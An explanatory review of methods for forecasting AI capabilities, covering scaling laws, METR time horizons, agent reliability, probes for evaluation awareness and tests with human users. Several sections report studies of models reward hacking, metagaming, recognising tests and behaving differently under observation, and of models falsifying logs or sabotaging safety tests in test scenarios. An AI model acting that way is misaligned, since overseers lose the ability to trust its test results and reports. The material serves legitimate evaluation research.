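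Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, forecast the ordinary score. They use the formula

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy after correcting for guessing, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that α is such that ten times the compute halves the right-hand side. Accuracy then becomes the square root of what it was. A model with 0.4% accuracy would go to about 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases. This is a simple power law, yet on an ordinary plot it would look like a sudden rise followed by a plateau.

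The team ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, from 0.5 on SciQ, a science quiz, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the paper reports an average miss of 1.5 points for the direct method, and 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in predicted loss that grow when the loss is converted to a score, as in the four-option exam above.

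They also extended the law to repeated attempts at HumanEval problems, where a model succeeds if any attempt passes. For models or numbers of attempts beyond those used to fit it, its predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

These results are consistent with the 39% found by Lourie and colleagues, because the conditions were more favourable. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple used 12 popular benchmarks and one training recipe, and in their main test they left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. They say reliable forecasts begin only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, although the law still worked for eight other tasks.

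A developer with a fixed training recipe can forecast the score on a task to within a few points, at least over a modest increase in compute, if small models already show some ability at that task. But the Apple team tested models straight after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and warns that later fine-tuning can change the scores.

### Inferring abilities from other scores

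A model's results on other tasks may predict its score on a given task better than its size does. Psychologists use latent-factor models to infer a few unobserved abilities from people's scores on many tests. Applied to language models, these methods tend to find one dominant ability that largely reflects model size. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to fix this by combining latent-factor models with scaling laws. In his model, size influences several abilities, which determine the benchmark scores, allowing for some measurement error.

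Kearns fitted the model to results on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, so his data show a trend across released models. Size alone explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. In an ordinary latent-factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the combined model, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%, although both still correlated with size.

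He then left out each task in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted task to predict the highest 20%. The mean squared error (on transformed scores) was 3.56 for size alone, 1.47 for an existing method that summarises a model's other benchmark scores, and 1.16 for the combined model. The combined model's improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. The experiment supports using other benchmark scores more strongly than it supports this way of combining them.

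### Choosing changes to a recommendation system

Recommendation systems, which choose the films or advertisements that people see, offer a test closer to a commercial decision. Engineers propose many changes to these systems, and retraining the full model to test each one is expensive, but a single small experiment can mislead them. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) added film genres to the input of a system based on the language model Llama. This made results worse with little training data but better with the full amount. The same change made a system based on another model, Qwen, worse at full scale.

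A method developed at Meta trains the changed model at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of full scale, fits a power law to the losses, and estimates the probability that the change will help at full scale. If model size and data shrink together, the five runs use about 55% as much compute as one full run. For a film recommender called HSTU, the rule is to accept a change if there is a more than 90% probability that it cuts loss by more than 1%.

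Chen and colleagues also trained the full-scale models, so their results can be used to check this rule. Of 30 changes to HSTU, the rule accepted 12, and 10 of those cut loss by more than 1%. One of the other two raised loss by 1%. The rule also rejected one change that would have cut loss by more than 1%, so it was right in 27 of 30 cases. It was less dependable for Wukong, an advertising model for which the team required a much smaller improvement. The method estimated a 91% probability that removing several inputs would succeed, but removing them increased loss. After one more training run, at 60% of full scale, that probability fell to zero.

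In their "A/B experiments", Chen and colleagues retrained a model with and without a change and compared the results on recorded data. The data were advertising clicks from Criteo, an advertising company, and film ratings from MovieLens, a public research collection. "A/B experiment" often means showing different versions of a product to different users, but Chen and colleagues report no test on live traffic. A lower loss on old records shows that a model predicts past choices better. It doesn't establish that people will click more or be happier with what they find once the model is live, because a live recommender influences what people see and therefore what they can choose.

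## Trends across released agents: task length and reliability

Controlled experiments like these end once a model is trained. Most forecasts about agents, which edit files, run programs and search the web, instead rest on a trend across released models. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. This trend covers models that people can use, but it lacks the control of a training experiment.

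### How METR measures a time horizon

Measuring a trend over several years requires one scale for weak and strong models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that ordinary benchmarks don't provide one, because models soon reach the top score and the harder test that follows has a different scale. METR instead grades tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time.

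METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

1. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. They adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each test task.
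3. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the agent gets the score without doing the task as intended, and re-score those runs.
4. METR fits a logistic curve to the results and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots h against release date and fits an exponential, which means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

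The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent works. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

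### What the curve implies at higher reliability

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the original task suite. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) uses this estimate as its example, giving it as "4 hours and 50 minutes". The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two horizons determine the curve relating success rate to task length. The task length for any success rate p is t = h·((1 − p)/p)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58.

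| Chance of success | Task length on the curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The last three rows are extrapolations from the fit, not METR measurements. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, even a perfect agent would fall short of 99%.

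The 2-minute figure could be wrong in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. If that holds for Opus 4.5, its success rate on 2-minute tasks may be little better than on 27-minute ones, and its 95% horizon may be shorter than the curve implies. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), a summary of the original study, reported that models much weaker than Opus 4.5 succeeded almost 100% of the time on the shortest tasks.

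### How fast the horizon grows

METR first estimated that the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new suite with more long tasks, and estimated the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the fitting. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 11, a four-month one by 64 and an 89-day one by nearly 300.

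Estimates for individual models have also become less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures to set an upper limit. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

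Fithian's result also implies that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lee gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), so most of that rise fell within the easier range of 3 to 30 minutes. The next rise, from 40 minutes to 12 hours, took 14 months and was entirely above that range. If the 12-hour estimate is roughly right, progress measured by difficulty has accelerated more than the plot shows.

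On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Its full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

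The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, similarly estimated at first that the length of cybersecurity task models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded even the revised trend. Task length grows eightfold in two years if it doubles every 8 months, and 34-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Anyone who planned around the first estimate would have correctly expected growth but badly misjudged how soon to prepare.

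### How scoring changes the result

In June 2026 METR published three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The figures depend on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The horizon is higher when those attempts count as successes than when they count as failures. At one doubling every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals a year and a half of progress, so the same model could appear well behind the trend or far ahead of it. The two higher figures are also above the 16-hour limit.

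How to score a run in which the agent cheats depends on what the score is for. A customer who wants a working program gains nothing from an agent that fools the tests, so for that customer the run is a failure. A safety team might see the same run as evidence that the model can find and use a loophole, though it is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task honestly.

Automatic scoring also limits which tasks can be on the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR acknowledged in 2025: no task involved other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons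 across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated every task on 16 "messiness" factors, chosen to capture how real work differs from the test, and agents did worse on the messier tasks. They also used a small set of real issues from METR's own code. Contractors took much longer to resolve these than the code's maintainers did, and agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted but worse than the maintainers' times did. A two-hour task in METR's sense is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and agents' time horizons would be shorter if they were expressed in an experienced employee's time.

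In later work, METR compared automatic tests with human judgement of whether an agent's code was good enough to merge into a project. Performance dropped substantially under human review. A maintainer may reject code that passes every test because it is hard to read or lacks documentation. To see how much this could affect a time horizon, suppose hypothetically that reviewers would accept half of all solutions that pass the tests, at any task length. Opus 4.5 would then produce mergeable code for 40% of 27-minute tasks, half its 80% pass rate on the automatic tests. It would have no 50% horizon at all, because that would require an automatic pass rate of 100%, which the logistic curve never reaches.

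### Reliability as a separate measurement

A company that deploys an agent needs to know its average success rate, but also whether the same request will succeed tomorrow and whether failures are harmless. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures of them. The main ones are below.

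| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result when it repeats a task? | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Does accuracy survive reworded requests, faulty tools and changed data formats? | Accuracy after the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
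| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how serious is it? | 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity |

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks. One always succeeds on the same 60%, so its outcome consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of succeeding on every task, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A company can learn which tasks to withhold from the first agent, but it has to check everything the second one does.

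The full consistency score also covers the agent's sequence of actions and its use of time and money. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare disaster, but their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. An agent that commits the most serious kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks.

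The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. In τ-bench, an airline's customer-service agent deals with simulated users and a database. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

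Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed when they repeated a task they had already solved. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded.

Some dimensions did improve. Recent models' confidence was closer to their average success rate, although on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. The team suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, because it gives full marks to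 a model that fails a task every time. A weak model's consistency score therefore falls when it starts to solve some of those tasks some of the time, even though it has become more useful.

The evidence has other limits. The study used two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, which cover little of what agents do, and it relied on a language model to judge safety violations. The team set most models to choose their most likely output, which reduces variation, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use than the study found. Even so, the results count against assuming that an agent's reliability will rise in step with its accuracy.

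Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a model with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent. But they say that current agents are far from that accuracy, and that developers keep making harder benchmarks and giving agents harder work.

### The dispute over extrapolation

The case for extrapolating starts from how long the exponential trend has lasted. METR sees no sign of a slowdown in its data, and it argues that fitting a curve that levels off would be guesswork, because small changes in the data would move the ceiling enormously. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, which it says suggests a median estimate of about three years until general human-level AI. It also expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets.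 In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but warns that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates a lot. So even people who expect rapid progress don't treat the doubling time as constant.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises METR's technical work but objects to its use of human time to measure difficulty and 50% as the standard of success. The 50% standard matters more for deployment, since few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of all assignments. METR replies that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend, and it expects the same at higher levels. If so, reliability should improve mostly with time. If Opus 4.5's curve kept its shape and the task length at each success rate doubled every four months, a successor would reach 95% success on 289-minute tasks in about two and a half years,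 or in more than four years if each doubling took seven months. But the results on GAIA and τ-bench give some reason to doubt that reliability will improve at the predicted rate.

The value of a 50% success rate also depends on how easily someone can check the results. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time, and easy checking would let someone identify it. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest a lower figure. If a third of tasks always succeed, a third never do and the rest succeed half the time, five attempts would produce a success on only about 66% of tasks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that even a low success rate would be transformative for some goals, such as a scientific breakthrough. But when an agent issues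 refunds with nobody checking, one failure in ten may be unacceptable.

The same post makes the more basic objection that benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not by how much, because equal steps in score may be very unequal steps in ability. Measuring tasks in human time doesn't avoid this problem, even though a minute is a real unit. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI either. This weakens forecasts of when a model will be able to do a particular job more than it weakens forecasts of direction.

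Data from inside AI companies now make it possible to check these trends against real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on the company's own research tasks. The last row of the table is a rough calculation, made by taking the geometric midpoint of each range and drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
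|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |

The implied horizon doubles about every five months, fairly close to METR's trend, but it is much shorter than METR's figures for models released months earlier. The doubling time is uncertain, since it would be under four months if the March figure for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%.

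Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations in the style of METR's chart overshoot these estimates by factors of 33 and 41. He also finds that the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

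The company researchers' expertise could explain part of the gap in level. According to Naam, METR expected that specialists like them might do its tasks up to ten times faster than its contractors, which would leave a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. The extrapolated values are also forecasters' inferences from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, rather than METR measurements. Slow growth at 80% is harder to explain. A constant gap would delay the forecast by a fixed number of months, but a widening gap means that task length is growing more slowly in the company's work than on the test. However, Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, whose researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved.

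Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, including the two models at the top of the index it publishes.

Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. A laboratory that used agents mostly for monitoring would have about three times the success rate of one that used the same agents mostly for writing that code.

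## Experiments on whether models recognise tests

A laboratory could adjust test results for its own mix of work by weighting each kind of task by how often it comes up. This assumes that a model behaves the same way on a given task in a test and in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, casts doubt on that assumption, because a language model may respond to signs of a test in its input.

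A simple calculation shows how this could distort a trend. Suppose a model recognises a share q of tests, misbehaves at rate r₁ when it recognises one, and misbehaves at rate r₀ otherwise. The rate on the test is then

T = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

Suppose every model in a series misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test (r₁) and 10% of the time when it doesn't (r₀), and that the share of tests recognised (q) rises from 20% to 80% as the models get larger. The rate of misbehaviour in tests then falls from 8.4% to 3.6%. If the models never mistake ordinary use for a test, they all still misbehave 10% of the time in use. Researchers could fit a smooth downward curve to the test results, but it would describe only behaviour in tests, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. The distortion in this example occurs only if larger models recognise more tests and models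 behave differently when they recognise one.

### How researchers measure recognition inside a model

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe checks whether these numbers carry a particular piece of information. Researchers can build one from pairs of prompts, where one prompt suggests a test and the other suggests ordinary use. They average the activations for each kind of prompt and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. To score a new prompt with activations a, they compute a·v by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

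AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores computed from a model's activations separate test prompts from ordinary ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen prompt from ordinary use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that ordinary prompts tend to score higher than test prompts, so some researchers report the distance from 0.5 instead. A high AUROC means that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but the model may not use it.

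### Whether recognition grows with model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied this method to 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1) and had 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The team tested its probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, kept each model's best layer, and plotted the AUROC's distance from 0.5 against model size. They report that this distance follows a power law, which they say can be used to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

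The team excluded Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models because their results were anomalous and earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen benchmark data in training. The appendix shows that recognition did not rise with size in these models, so the claim that the law holds across families depends on leaving out a family that contradicts it. The paper gives no exponent and names only ten models outside the Qwen family. Formatting also affected the results, since GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives. No power law of this kind can continue indefinitely, because an AUROC can't differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5.

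In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (June 2026), Manek repeated the method on 11 models, this time including Qwen 2.5, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from deployment. The results for the two families with at least three sizes are below.

| Model | Parameters | Best probe AUROC | Accuracy when asked |
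|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be chance. The fall in Gemma 2 is too large to be chance. Manek also checked for signs that the models had memorised the test by giving them the first 60% of a question. Qwen models were no better than the others at reproducing the rest, which counts against simple memorisation, although the models may still have read about AI testing more generally.

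Manek attributes the disagreement to the earlier study testing only one or two model sizes in most families. That criticism doesn't apply to Gemma 3, since Chaudhary's team tested five sizes of it. The studies also used different versions of Gemma and Llama, and Manek's largest model had 32 billion parameters, so each study's curve could be accurate for the models it tested. Qwen's results in both studies are evidence against a single law for all families.

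To test whether a narrower law holds, researchers would need to run both sets of models through the same procedure, using several test collections and reporting error bars, and predict a larger model's result before measuring it. A series of models that differ only in size would be better still, because both existing studies compare released models whose training may differ in other ways.

Size may not be the most important factor in whether a model recognises tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models from seven families to classify transcripts as tests or real use. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. At that rate, a model would have to be between 5 and about 270 times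 larger to gain as much from size alone. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

### Exam format as a confounder

A probe can score well at detecting tests simply because most test prompts look like exam questions and most user prompts look like chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, checked this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Devbunova trained probes to tell benchmark questions from chat messages, then used another model to rewrite the chat messages as exam-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Making the messages more formal without changing their layout had almost no effect.

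When Devbunova included both layouts in the training data for both contexts, the error fell to 7.2%. This suggests that the activations hold some information about context. However, all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Neither kind of probe classified any prompts from two collections of harmful requests as tests, even though researchers use those collections to test safety.

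The two scaling studies built their probes from synthetic pairs, so Devbunova's result doesn't directly apply to them, but neither study separated format from context. When Nayan and colleagues asked models to classify Devbunova's prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and one Gemma 2 model's score fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508, close to chance. A model that reacts to exam format could still behave differently on tests, even if it has no broader concept of a test. Format sensitivity changes the forecast of deployed behaviour, because a user who pastes in homework could trigger the same reaction.

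### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Williams and colleagues studied a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a fresh conversation, they showed it complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each was a test. It classified 5.38% of production conversations as tests, along with 5.12% of replayed ones, in which it had written a new answer to the opening of a real conversation. It correctly identified 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, depending on the group. Its reasoning relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The production conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved school assignments and users informally trying out the model.

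A correct answer to this question doesn't show that the model reasoned about it during the task, so the team used other monitors to read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before its answers. One looked for statements that the task was a test of alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers intend. Another looked for metagaming, a broader category. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's own story. For example, reasoning about whether hidden checks will run on the model's code is metagaming, even if the model never decides whether it is in a test.

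| | Recognised as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Tests of capability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but how often it mentioned being tested varied greatly. A monitor found such mentions in 26.8% of the 10,000 scheming runs, mostly in one scenario about sabotaging a safety test. That scenario supplied about 6,000 of the runs and had a rate of 43.7%. The monitor found no mentions in eight of the other 14 scenarios.

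If GPT-5.2 recognised tests as reliably during its work as it does when asked, q would be close to 1, and traditional tests would measure r₁ but provide almost no information about r₀. Replayed conversations would avoid much of this problem, because only a small share of them look like tests, about the same share as in real use.

A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to what its activations contain. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could separate tests from real use in all six of their open-weight models, with AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet the language model that graded the answers found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. For individual prompts, the correlation between probe scores and these grades was below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than with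 a random direction. Steering, which here meant adding the probe's direction to a model's activations while it wrote, did make mentions of being tested more common in several models.

Training can also change how often a model mentions tests without making it better at recognising them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, during part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. Its reasoning mentioned alignment testing in 2% of alignment tests at first and 20.6% later, but it did not get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked. A forecast of one measure can therefore be wrong for the other.

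### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published a study in which the released o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like an alignment test. According to Schoen and Nitishinskaya, this recognition causally affected how often the model misbehaved. Their later experiments show that the effect was not always in the same direction. In a scenario about falsifying answers to a safety board, reasoning about oversight increased during training, while the rate of misbehaviour fluctuated with no significant net change. When they steered o3 along directions meant to separate tests from deployment, the results were mixed, and in some tests steering in either direction removed the misbehaviour.

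Changes between the end of that training and o3's release were just as uneven. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where a high score would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model behaves better in the log scenario because its motives improved or because it still metagames without writing it down. If it still metagames, the fall in visible metagaming would be falsely reassuring.

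A language model monitor rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected GPT-5.2's decisions. Williams and colleagues report average scores of 50.5 in tests of scheming and 72.7 in tests of reward hacking, compared with 0.08 in production. These large differences suggest that metagaming affects the model's behaviour, but the scores are the monitor's judgement of the text it read. Only an experiment that removed the metagaming could establish how GPT-5.2 would have behaved without it.

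Nayan and colleagues tested this more directly by giving 35 open-weight models the same harmful requests with different framings. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, as one would expect if models behave better under test, but it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. In a separate test, steering a Llama model towards "deployment" made it safer and steering it towards "evaluation" made it less safe, whereas the usual worry is that models behave more safely in tests. The models best at recognising tests were the least swayed by framing, even after the team controlled for size.

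These are small or medium-sized models, and telling a model that someone will grade it is different from the model working this out itself. The results also depended on the scoring method. A language-model judge found significant effects in 21 of 140 comparisons, whereas a keyword search found one.

Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025) in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%. This gap is the change in how often a model complies with requests when it has reason to think its answers are being observed. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) compared how 15 models' reasoning responded to cues in a user's message and in a tool's output. Excluding runs in which the model mentioned a test did not reduce any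 model's gap between the two by more than 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. However, such runs were rare, under 5% in every condition for 11 of the models, and the filter would miss cases where a model recognised a test but didn't write that down.

Developers now report these measures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing before release. According to a 2026 Anthropic system card cited by Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator had no trustworthy estimate of r₀, the rate of misbehaviour when the model doesn't think it is in a test, though the mentions didn't prove that the model was behaving better than it would in use.

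## Experiments with people in place of test scripts

A model could behave differently in use than in a test, even if it never noticed that it was being tested, because most tests contain no people. Many tests of agents rely on a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer by following written instructions. A customer who supplies every detail at once gives the agent an easier job than one who answers in fragments, so the choice of simulated user can change the result. To measure this effect, researchers have replaced the simulated user with people while keeping the model and tasks the same.

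### Simulated customers and real ones

τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, normally uses a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer instead. They covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, with three people per task, and the agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The team then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

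The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. It therefore failed 1.6 times as often with people (36.4%) as with those simulators (22.2%), so a developer relying on them would underestimate the failure rate. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

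Simulators tended to be more forthcoming and more patient than people. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15% of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49%. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave only a name and postcode and later wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation, whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add bags to a different booking.

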